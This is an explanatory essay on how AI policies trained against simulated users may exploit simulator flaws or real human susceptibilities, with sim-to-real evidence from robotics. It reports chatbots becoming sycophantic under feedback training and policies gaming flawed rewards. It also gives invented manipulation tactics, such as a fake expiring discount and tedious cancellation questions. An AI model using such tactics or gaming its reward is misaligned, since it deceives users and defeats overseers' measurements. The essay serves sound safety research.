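# When AI policies exploit flaws in simulated users instead of real human weaknesses

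## Simulated users and the two ways they mislead

A user simulator is a program that stands in for a person while developers train or test an AI system. Researchers use simulators to find out whether a system rewarded for pleasing people would learn to manipulate them. The system may exploit a defect that only the simulator has, in which case the researchers report a danger that people do not face. The simulator may also lack a weakness that people have, which makes the system look safer than it is.

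Developers who want to train a personal advice chatbot to give replies that users like can have a second language model read each reply as a user would and score it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of set-up, with scores from 1 to 10 standing in for the thumbs-up button. Suppose that after some rounds of training the chatbot tells everyone that their plans are brilliant and that their quarrels are the other person's fault, and its scores go up. The developers still can't tell from the scores whether this flattery would have worked on a person.

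Real people may well favor a sycophantic AI too, meaning one that agrees with and validates the user too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in all. Participants rated a sycophantic AI's replies about 9% higher in quality than those of a non-sycophantic one, and they trusted the sycophantic AI more. Feedback from real users has had a similar effect on a chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to its GPT-4o model that, among other changes, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The model became noticeably more sycophantic. The small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it, but the company withdrew it within days of launch.

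But the simulated score alone could not have settled the matter. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer in 165 customer-service tasks. The models gave more positive feedback than the people did. GPT-5.1's overall rating, for example, was higher than people's by 18% of the scale. This would do little harm if a simulator raised the score of every reply equally, because training depends on which replies score higher than others. It becomes a problem when the simulator overrates one kind of reply more than the rest, as it could well do with flattery.

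### How a system learns from a simulated user

A policy is the rule an AI system uses to choose what to do or say. For a chatbot, the policy is the trained model, which takes in the conversation so far and produces the next reply. The reward is the number that training tries to raise. In reinforcement learning, as OpenAI explains it, developers give the model a prompt, have it write responses, rate them, and adjust the model so that highly rated responses become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. They then repeat the process. If flattering replies receive higher rewards, they become more common, even if nobody asked for flattery.

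In this loop, a simulated user can supply the reward, as in the advice example, and it can write the user's next message. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the user as part of the assistant's training environment, because the user's reaction to each reply determines the situation the assistant faces next. A policy can therefore exploit a simulator's errors even if something else supplies the reward, for example by steering the simulated user into an easy conversation that a real person would refuse. The reality gap is the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and in the world. An effect transfers if it persists when the policy moves from the simulator to real people.

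### Kinds of user simulator

The oldest simulators are hand-written. A well-known design for dialogue systems keeps a stack of the user's goals and picks the user's next move by fixed rules. *MUSE* (2026) describes such rules as controllable but laborious to write and hard to extend to new subjects. In recommendation research, a few equations can simulate the user, for example by modeling how likely a person with given tastes is to click on an item and how the click then shifts those tastes.

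A model fitted to behavioral data, whether usage logs or experimental results, spares the designer most of that work. But it is harder to interpret, according to *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025). The data also covers only how people responded to the systems in use when it was collected, and a policy in training may take actions that none of those systems took.

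Most recent work uses language models. A role-playing simulator is a language model prompted to act as a user, and it is popular largely because it needs no human data. But developers have trained these models to be good assistants, which affects how they play users. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) describe role-played users as cooperative and well organized, whereas real users reveal what they want bit by bit and phrase it badly. They also found that better assistants make worse simulated users.

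Instead of asking a language model to role-play a user, researchers can fine-tune one on what real users wrote. Naous and colleagues trained a model on 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT to predict the user's side, given a short summary of the user's goal and the conversation so far. The model also learned when to end a conversation, whereas role-playing simulators rarely end one on their own. GPT-4o's success rate on coding and mathematics problems fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when this simulator replaced a role-playing one.

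The evidence that fine-tuning solves the problem is mixed. Suh and colleagues trained assistants against both fine-tuned and role-playing simulators and had 283 people judge them. People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the original, untrained assistant 58% of the time. For the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator, the figure was 51%, which is no detectable improvement. On the customer-service tasks of Zhou and colleagues, however, the fine-tuned simulator from *Flipping the Dialogue* scored 62 out of 100 for resemblance to people, well below the best role-playing model at 76. (Groups of people, compared with one another, scored about 93.) The tasks differ, since natural phrasing helps in open-ended chat, while a customer-service user must convey particular details. Both kinds of simulator remain in use. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task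 And Still Sound Natural* (2026) compares its new fine-tuned simulator with earlier ones and with role-playing models as recent as GPT-5.6. Neither Suh's study nor Zhou's measured whether simulated users give way to manipulation as people do.

### Why researchers do not simply use people

Researchers use simulated users partly because they are faster and cheaper than real people. Reinforcement learning needs fresh conversations with each new version of the policy, because old conversations show how users reacted to an earlier version. Williams and colleagues prepared about 128,000 opening prompts for their simulated users. By comparison, the live-chat experiment of Cheng and colleagues, which was large for the field, had 800 participants with eight rounds of conversation each.

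The ethical reason weighs more in this subject than in most, because training a manipulator on people would mean letting it succeed with some of them and then reinforcing whatever had worked. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) shows roughly how far a study with people can go. Most of the 10,101 participants talked with a Google DeepMind model that was pursuing a covert goal. The researchers regard causing real harm in an experiment as indefensible, and they kept the potential harm low and debriefed everyone afterwards. They were also testing a finished model, not training one on the people it manipulated. Researchers therefore depend most on simulation for the behaviors that would do the most damage, which are also the hardest to check against people.

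### What counts as manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues contrast manipulation with rational persuasion. A rational persuader openly offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the other person's scrutiny. A manipulator deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. But "deliberately" doesn't fit well when training produces a manipulative policy that nobody planned, which is the case that worries Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. For a working definition, we can leave out motive and call manipulation any influence on what a person believes, feels or does that works by bypassing or impairing their reasoning. A susceptibility is a real tendency, in some or all people, that such influence can exploit.

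The definition of manipulation is not settled. Carroll and colleagues find that definitions depend on four things: whether the system has an incentive to influence the person, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. On covertness, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that experts often define manipulation by the target's lack of full awareness, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) also stresses hidden intentions. But people commonly call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though they are hard to miss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out. The same entry raises a difficulty for the working definition. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may influence people without telling them anything new, and they are not obviously manipulative. Some philosophers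 conclude that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will ever define manipulation.

Researchers and regulators also disagree about the role of harm. The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, whereas Akbulut and colleagues treat the attempt to subvert someone's reasoning as a harm in itself. Under the working definition, the flattering chatbot manipulates if its praise earns the thumbs-up by appealing to the user's wish for approval rather than through the quality of the advice. If manipulation must be covert, the chatbot manipulates only if users don't see through the praise. Under the AI Act, the flattery is prohibited only if it also harms users significantly or is likely to.

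All these definitions concern people. A simulated user can give a high score, but it is doubtful whether it has any reasoning to bypass. "Manipulating a simulator" is therefore shorthand for using a strategy on it that would be manipulative if it worked the same way on a person.

### The four cases

In this section, a strategy works if it changes the outcome that researchers measure, such as a rating or a purchase, compared with what would have happened without it. Whether a strategy works is separate from how often a system tries it. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far people changed their minds. In the invented examples below, a chatbot earns a reward whenever a customer who wants to cancel a subscription decides to keep it.

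| Works on the simulator? | Works on people? | Result | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct warning | The chatbot makes up a discount that expires tonight. Simulated and real customers both stay. |
| Yes | No | False alarm | The chatbot writes that the customer has already agreed to stay. The simulated customer plays along; real customers object and cancel. |
| No | Yes | False reassurance | The chatbot stretches the cancellation over twenty tedious questions. The simulated customer never tires and cancels; many real customers give up. |
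| No | No | Correct all-clear | The chatbot praises the company's founder. Everyone cancels. |

A false alarm comes from a simulator artifact, a response that real people would not give in the same situation. False reassurance occurs when real people have a susceptibility that the simulator lacks. False reassurance is the more serious error because it lets a harmful behavior reach the public, while a false alarm may send developers after a harmless one and makes the next warning somewhat less credible. False reassurance can also arise during training, before any test. If the simulated customer never gives up, the chatbot is never rewarded for asking the twenty questions and never learns to ask them, so tests find no problem until someone trains it on real customers.

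One policy can fit several rows at once. A chatbot may raise its rating both with flattery that people also enjoy and with a stock phrase that works only on the simulator. The total score does not separate the two, and training favors whichever raises the score more in simulation.

The yes and no entries in the table also hide differences of degree. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants read about someone else's conflict and answered as if they were that person. Those who received a sycophantic reply rated themselves 62% more in the right than those who received a non-sycophantic one. In another experiment, where participants discussed a conflict of their own in a live chat, the difference was 25%. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of imagining a conflict, but it shows how even a human stand-in can get the direction of an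 effect right and its size wrong.

The effect of a strategy also depends on what it is compared with. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave people one of four versions of the same model. People found the version told to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But the most flattering version did not score significantly better than the unmodified model, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark. Each study had about fifty people per version, so it could have missed a modest difference. Still, a simulator that kept giving higher ratings as flattery increased might be right about mild flattery but overestimate how much people like more of it.

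People also differ from one another. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, far more than a third, but the rest preferred one of the other two. The same strategy can therefore belong in the first row of the table for one user and the second for another. A simulator that resembles the average customer may miss a tactic that works on one person in fifty, and a popular chatbot talks to many such people.

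## How optimization finds a simulator's errors

A user simulator can score nearly every strategy accurately and still mislead researchers, because training pushes the policy toward the strategies that score highest, including any that the simulator overrates.

A strategy's effect on simulated users (s) is its effect on real people (r) plus the simulator's error (e), so s = r + e. Developers see only s during training. In a false alarm, r is small or zero and e is large and positive. In false reassurance, r is large but a negative e cancels it.

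### Picking the winner

Even if a simulator's errors average out to zero, it will usually exaggerate the effect of the strategy that scores best. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows this for decisions in general. People who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased, because an option is more likely to rank first when its error is positive.

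Suppose a search tries 1,000 strategies against a simulator. The strategies' real effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point, so most do little and some backfire. The simulator's errors are independent of the real effects and are also normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Each simulated effect is the real effect plus the error, so the simulated effects have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning strategy scores about 7.2 points on average in the simulator.

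The winner's expected real effect is its score multiplied by the share of the variance that comes from real effects, which is one fifth. That gives about 1.4 points, and the other four fifths of the apparent effect are error. The winner is still expected to do better than the average strategy, which has no real effect. It would fail to work on people or backfire in only about one search in twenty. With errors like these, researchers would usually be right that the strategy works but would overestimate its effect.

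The numbers change with the size of the search and of the errors:

| Strategies tried | Standard deviation of errors | Winner's simulated effect | Winner's expected real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 10.9 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

A search over more strategies exaggerates the winner's effect by more points, as *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search for better designs, also notes. But the winner's real effect grows too. Reducing the errors to a quarter of their size raises the real effect more than trying a thousand times as many strategies. The exaggeration is also smaller if one option is clearly better than the others. For three options of equal value, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper puts the expected exaggeration at 0.85 standard deviations of the error.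 It falls to 0.07 if the true values lie three standard deviations apart.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions, scored each rewrite on a small set of test questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. With 16 questions, the best rewrite's real advantage over its rivals was between 1% and 51% of the measured advantage, depending on the setting. The Gaussian model predicted this ratio fairly well, but overestimated it where an occasional rewrite was disastrous.

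Hu and Tang could reduce the errors by adding questions. After many rounds, the final score exceeded the true accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Running more simulated conversations similarly reduces random error, but it doesn't reduce the error from a simulator artifact, because the artifact recurs in the new conversations.

A second simulator built in the same way may not help either. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) created an artificial version of matching refugees to cities, in which no matching method could raise employment above the level achieved by random assignment. The standard approach, which uses a model fitted to past data both to choose the matches and to predict their benefit, still reported gains of around 60%. They also prove that evaluating the choices with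 a separate model, fitted to separate data, doesn't fix the problem, because both models can have the same bias.

Robotics researchers know the curse as simulation optimization bias. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, consider a policy trained in several versions of a simulator, each with randomly drawn values for properties such as mass and friction. The bias is the best score that a policy can reach on the drawn versions, averaged over possible draws, minus the best score that any single policy can reach across all versions. They prove that it is never negative and that, on average, drawing more versions never makes it larger. But they assume that the real world is one more draw from the same collection. Drawing more versions does not remove an error common to all of them, such as one that let simulated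 robots slide along walls. Similarly, simulating a hundred customers with one language model would not remove an error common to all those customers.

### When a few errors are enormous

When errors follow a bell curve, very large ones almost never happen. Suppose one of the thousand strategies triggers a glitch that adds 20 points, perhaps because a stock phrase makes the simulated user agree to anything. That strategy wins practically every search. Since the glitch is unrelated to how real people respond, the winner's expected real effect is zero, the same as for a strategy picked at random.

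Errors that are usually small but sometimes enormous have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes the expected real effect of options that score above a threshold as that threshold rises. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the real effects much less so, and the two are independent, the expected real effect falls back to that of an average option. If the errors are light-tailed instead, and real effects have no upper limit, the expected real effect keeps growing. In the heavy-tailed case, more search against a flawed simulator therefore eventually gives no real benefit over choosing an average option.

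It is unclear which case describes simulated users. Kwa and colleagues examined two models that score chatbot replies and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. But the distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about the errors, and neither model played a user. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors are independent of real quality in practice. A limited scale, such as the 1-to-10 scale Williams and colleagues used, rules out unlimited errors, although a glitch can still produce a 10.

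### Errors over a whole conversation

So far each strategy has had a single score. In a conversation, errors can build up, because one unrealistic answer from the simulated user leads to a situation that might never have arisen with a person. The simulation lemma, a basic result in reinforcement learning, puts an upper limit on the error in the total score.

It assumes that the real and the simulated conversation have the same possible states and the same possible replies. A state has to include everything that affects what happens next, which for a person means their mood and patience as well as the text so far. The same policy runs in both, and the reward for each turn lies between 0 and 1. In no state is the expected reward wrong by more than ρ, and in no state does the simulator put more than a share p of the probability on the wrong next state. For example, if 30% of real customers would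 cancel at some point but only 25% of simulated ones do, p is at least 0.05. Finally, a discount factor γ makes each later turn count for less, which is equivalent to the conversation continuing with probability γ after each turn. The expected total rewards in simulation and in reality then differ by at most:

ρ/(1 − γ) + γp/(1 − γ)²

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that this is often far too large and derived the smallest bound that always holds:

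1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ρ)/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ = 0.9, conversations last ten turns on average and the total reward can't exceed 10. If the simulator has the rewards right but misplaces 5% of the probability at every turn, the original bound is 4.5 and the tight bound is 3.1. For conversations that last a hundred turns on average, the original bound is 495, which is useless because the total reward can't exceed 100, and the tight bound is 83. These are worst cases, and many simulators will do better, but a small error per turn can account for most of the reward in a long conversation. Lobel and Parr also show that the best policy in the simulator can fall short of the best policy in reality by up to twice the bound.

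Serban, Sankar and colleagues (*The Bottleneck Simulator*, 2018) derived a similar bound for policies learned in a simulator fitted to data, and used such a simulator to train a system that selects a chatbot's replies. Both bounds depend on the largest error in any state after any reply. Developers rarely know this error for a simulated user, but they can measure the average error on logged conversations.

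### Why accuracy on logged conversations is not enough

Suppose one in 10,000 chatbot replies in the logs uses a certain guilt trip. A simulator that is completely wrong about the guilt trip and perfect about everything else has an average error of 0.0001 on the logs, where 1 means completely wrong. If simulated users always give in to the guilt trip, training may produce a policy that uses it in half of its replies. The simulator's average error on those replies and the rest of the policy's output is then 0.5, 5,000 times as large, although the simulator has not changed.

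This is an example of distribution shift, where a system meets a different mix of situations from the one in its data. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) describes it with a coverage constant, κ. If the policy takes each action in each situation at most κ times as often as that pairing occurs in the data, the simulator's error under the policy is at most κ times its error on the data. If the policy does something absent from the data, no finite κ exists and the guarantee does not hold.

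Data that covers every option equally is not always enough either. Bastani and colleagues give an example that we can read as a chatbot pressing customers to stay. Suppose more pressure keeps more customers up to 99% of the maximum pressure, after which the effect drops to zero. A straight line fitted to unlimited data on all levels of pressure has a typical error of only 6% of the best outcome. But the line is highest at full pressure, where it predicts 99.5% of the best outcome and the true outcome is zero. A policy trained against this model would choose full pressure.

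Extrapolation errors are errors about actions that are rare or absent in the data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trained a system to control a simulated hopping robot from a fixed record of a million steps by an expert. The system quickly learned to do things that the expert did not do, because it overestimated their value, and it failed at the task. It estimated the value of actions directly instead of building a simulator, but a simulator fitted to logs has to extrapolate in the same way. Extrapolation can overrate or underrate an action, and maximization favors the overrated ones. A system that learns only from old data will not discover the mistake, because it cannot try the overrated action in the world.

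### What more search cannot find

A large negative error keeps the search from finding a strategy that works on people. Suppose a strategy would move people by 5 points but has no effect on the simulated user. Its score of 0 ranks it about 500th out of the 1,000 strategies in the earlier example. Trying a million strategies raises the winning score from 7.2 to 10.9, which puts this one even further behind. Like the twenty cancellation questions, it gets no extra reward in training. If it has a drawback, such as making the conversation longer, training will tend to remove it.

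In the example, even ordinary errors hide most of the danger, because the search rarely picks the strategy that works best on people. That strategy has a real effect of about 3.2 points and needs an error of about +4 to win, which happens in only a few searches out of a hundred.

False alarms are also easier to discover. If developers test the winning strategy on people, as researchers have done with strategies learned from a model of human choices, they can see whether its effect is smaller than the simulator predicted. They learn nothing from this test about the strategies that the search rejected.

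New data from ordinary use may not correct those errors. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg et al., 2026) gives the example of a shop that always orders the same amount and sells out. The shop learns that all its stock sold, but not whether a larger order would also have sold out. A simulator updated with the shop's data can stay wrong about larger orders indefinitely. Likewise, logs from a well-behaved chatbot can improve a simulator's predictions of how people react to well-behaved replies, but without further assumptions they can't show how people would react to a manipulative tactic the chatbot never used.

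### What the usual remedies do to each error

Most remedies come from fields where designers want a policy that works in the world, so overrating a policy is worse for them than overlooking a good one. In tests for manipulation, the worse error is overlooking a policy that would manipulate real people.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to discount the winner's score, as in the reduction from 7.2 to 1.4 points. When Hu and Tang discounted their winners' measured advantages, the average went from 5.0 points too high to within 0.6 points of the truth. But the discount depends on the typical size of the errors, which Hu and Tang could estimate from the scores on individual questions. Estimating it for simulator artifacts requires data from people. Discounting the winner's score also doesn't bring back a strategy that the search rejected.

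Early stopping amounts to a smaller search. With ten strategies instead of 1,000, the winner's expected error drops from 5.8 to 2.8 points, but its real effect also halves. Stopping early is more useful against rare glitches, which a short search may never reach. Muratore and colleagues' rule is to end training once the policy does nearly as well in newly sampled versions of the simulator as policies trained on those versions. A short search also finds fewer of the tactics that would work on people, which is a drawback for someone testing a chatbot.

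Another remedy is to penalize the policy for behaving unlike the data. Fujimoto and colleagues restrict it to actions that resemble recorded ones. Chatbot developers often use a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's replies become less like the original model's. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail if errors are heavy-tailed. If a glitch is worth 1,000 points, using it in 1% of conversations raises the average by 10 points, even if the other 99% don't change. The penalty stays small as long as the original model occasionally used the glitch too. Such penalties also discourage manipulative tactics that no earlier system has tried, whether or not they would work on people.

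Pessimism means assuming the worst where there is little evidence. A common method is to train several simulators, called an ensemble, and subtract a penalty from the reward where they disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general formula as r̃ = r − λu, where r is the predicted reward, u the uncertainty and λ the strength of the penalty. Suppose five simulators score one reply 2, 9, 3, 1 and 10, and all score another reply 4. The first reply has the higher average, 5, but its scores have a standard deviation of 3.7. If u is the standard deviation and λ = 1, the first reply's score falls to 1.3 while the second's stays at 4, so training favors the second reply.

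This removes errors that differ between the simulators and keeps those they share. Simulators fitted to the same logs, or built on the same language model, may well share many. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the predicted uncertainty may not match reality outside the data, where it matters most. Caution during training also doesn't guarantee good behavior afterwards. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that models trained more conservatively on fixed data exploited flaws in their reward more when training continued with fresh attempts.

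Pessimism can make false reassurance worse. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a pessimistic policy avoids regions where the data is uninformative, even if their true value is high. Suppose only one of the five simulators has a weakness that people really have, and the scores are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. Subtracting the standard deviation of 4 from the average of 2 gives a penalized score of −2, which hides the only warning of that weakness.

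Systems that can still collect data usually do the reverse and give uncertain actions a bonus, so that they try them and learn from the result. Researchers looking for manipulation could similarly treat disagreement between simulators as a reason to test a strategy on people, within ethical limits. But if all five simulators lack the weakness that a strategy exploits, they all give it a score of 0, and there is no disagreement to prompt a test.

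## What robotics and recommendation learned about simulators

Robotics researchers can run the same policy in a simulator and on a robot, and online shops can train a policy on simulated customers and then test it on real ones. Both fields have therefore measured how well simulated results carry over to the real world, which researchers who simulate conversations have done less often.

### The Habitat navigation study

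Habitat is a simulator in which a virtual robot moves through 3D scans of real buildings. In 2019 it hosted a navigation contest run entirely in simulation. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) asked whether a model that beats another in Habitat would also beat it on a real robot.

The researchers trained nine models by reinforcement learning, each for 500 million steps. Some models received color images, some received depth-sensor readings, and some estimated depth from the images. The simulator's settings during training also varied. The task was to reach a point, given its distance and direction, and stop within 20 centimeters of it. For the test, the researchers arranged cardboard obstacles in three layouts in a 6.5-by-10-meter lab and scanned each layout to make a virtual copy. In each layout, every model made each of five trips three times, both in the lab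 and in the virtual copy. The 405 real trips took 40.5 hours, and the 405 simulated ones took less than a minute.

Each model then had a pair of scores, sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ in reality. The sim-vs-real correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two, where s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all policies:

Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²]

It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and near 0 if performance in simulation has no linear relation to performance in reality.

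With the contest's settings, the correlation between success rates in the simulator and on the robot was 0.18. Nearly all the models reached the goal almost every time in the simulator, but their success on the robot varied widely. A second score, which gives more credit for shorter routes, had a correlation of 0.60 and put 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order.

One cause was the way Habitat handled collisions. A virtual robot that ran into a wall slid along it, as characters do in many video games to make movement smoother for players. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even if the line cut through a wall. Trained models used this to take shortcuts that were impossible for the real robot, which stopped when it touched a wall. One color-camera model scored 0.80 out of 1 for its routes in the virtual lab, 0.64 after the researchers switched sliding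 off, and 0.61 on the real robot.

The researchers then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The simulation matched reality best with no sliding and no random error. The correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route score, and the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from nine to five. The model with the best routes on the robot had already ranked first in the virtual lab, but its lead there in the route score grew from 0.01 to 0.06.

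These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best of 22 settings using the same nine models' real results. With only nine models, the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97, even before accounting for that selection. But the improvement has a plain physical explanation, so it is unlikely to be only luck.

A high correlation also does not rule out a false alarm. If every chatbot's effect on people were a tenth of its effect on simulated users, the correlation would still be 1. The correlation also describes only the policies that researchers tested, so further training in the corrected simulator could uncover another flaw that none of the nine models had used.

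### Other exploits in simulated physics

Researchers had seen such exploits long before Habitat. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes from people who use evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary and select candidate designs. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures selected for swimming speed. His simulator calculated motion in small time steps, and errors could build up during fast movement. Some creatures twitched small body parts rapidly, and the errors added energy that propelled them quickly through the water.

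In 1997, Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to look for software that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulator then calculated no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, and the solutions received perfect scores. Rare, enormous errors like this one make more search worthless. Feldt became suspicious because the results were too good for such a hard problem.

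### Do newer simulators rank robot policies correctly?

The 2026 evidence on simulators is mixed. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with real robot arms on nine tabletop tasks. The five policies turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers changed the lighting and image quality, the table layout, the wording of the instruction, or the object to handle, and ranked the policies under each kind of change. Spearman's rank correlation, shown below, is 1 if the simulated and real rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

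| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real one perfectly when the wording changed, but was no better than chance when the appearance changed. A simulator's overall correlation with real results can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on any one question. The real rankings are also uncertain, because each policy had only five real trials per task for each kind of change.

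REALM's average rose to 0.875 after the researchers trained the policies lightly on demonstrations from the simulator. More training did not help. With twenty demonstrations per task, the rankings still agreed fairly well, but REALM was worse than before at showing which changes hurt the policies most. The researchers think the policies had overfitted to the simulator.

Other recent results are more encouraging. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), the better of two policies scored higher in simulations reconstructed from real scenes in eight of nine comparisons. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) finds faults in the code that checks whether a simulated robot has succeeded, but fixing them left the ranking of policies unchanged on all three benchmarks. *X2Real* (2026), from the robotics company X Square Robot, reports a correlation of 0.84, but only for the scores of a single model, so it doesn't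 show that better policies score higher in the simulator.

Some newer simulators are neural networks that generate video of the predicted results of a robot's actions. According to *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), several of these ranked two robot policies in the wrong order when they generated video in only two steps to save time, while two models trained with a different method ranked them correctly. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tests seven such models on how and when policies fail, not just how often, and finds substantial gaps.

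Simulators seem to be less reliable for training policies than for comparing them. Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, compared five vision models on several robots. Scores on a general simulated benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with real performance. In simulations built to match the real tasks, the correlation was 0.895. But these comparisons paired policies trained on simulated demonstrations with policies trained on real ones. When the researchers moved the simulation-trained policies onto the robots, most failed. On one task, moving an arm to a given position, they succeeded 80% to 97% of the time in simulation and never in reality. The exception was navigation, where one simulation-trained policy reached its goal in 90% of real trials. The failed policies had imitated demonstrations and had not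 maximized a score, so differences between the simulator and the lab were enough to make them fail, without any exploit.

*World-Gymnast* (2026) describes a similar failure with reinforcement learning. A policy trained in SIMPLER on virtual copies of the exact test tasks transferred poorly to the real robot. A policy trained in a video-generating simulator did better on all but one of the tasks, even though it had not trained on them. Part of the reason may be that the first policy seldom completed a task in SIMPLER, so it received too little reward to learn from.

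### How roboticists keep policies from exploiting a simulator

One of the oldest remedies is to make the unreliable parts of a simulator useless to the policy. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes Jakobi's 1997 proposal to hide badly modeled effects in an "envelope of noise". The engineer decides which effects the simulator gets wrong and makes them vary at random from one run to the next, so a policy that depends on any of them does badly on average.

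Suppose sliding along a wall saves a robot 3 seconds, but the engineer doesn't trust the simulated collisions. The simulator could let the robot slide in a third of the runs and stop it in the others, delaying it by 20 seconds. The shortcut then loses about 12 seconds on average, so training drops it, even if real robots could slide. Jakobi used this method successfully on a six-legged robot, but Mouret and colleagues object that he gave no general way to choose what to randomize or by how much. They find it hard to know where to add noise for a walking robot, whose every step depends on contact with the ground.

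Domain randomization, the kind of training that Muratore and colleagues analyzed, applies randomness more widely. The designer lists properties whose real values are uncertain, such as friction, mass or lighting, and sets a plausible range for each. Every training run draws new values from these ranges, and the policy learns to do well on average across them. Sadek, Bono and colleagues (2021), in *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots*, describe this as treating the real world as one more random version of the simulator. If the real values lie within the ranges, a policy that works throughout them should also work in reality, except where every version of the simulator shares the same error.

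The Habitat study offers some support for training with randomness. For all three kinds of visual input, the model trained with the full amount of random movement error took better routes on the robot than the one trained with half as much. With the depth sensor, the scores were 0.74 and 0.59. Each setting had only one model, so the differences could be partly luck. In testing, however, the same random error made the simulator's results less predictive of the robot's performance, perhaps because it did not match the robot's actual errors in the lab.

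Engineers can also fit the simulator to real data. They record how a robot moves in response to a series of commands, give the simulated robot the same commands, and adjust the simulator until the two movements match. X2Real did this until its simulated arms stayed within millimeters of the real ones. But fitting can only adjust what the simulator already contains. Mouret and colleagues note, for example, that a simulator for rigid bodies is unlikely ever to model flowing water well.

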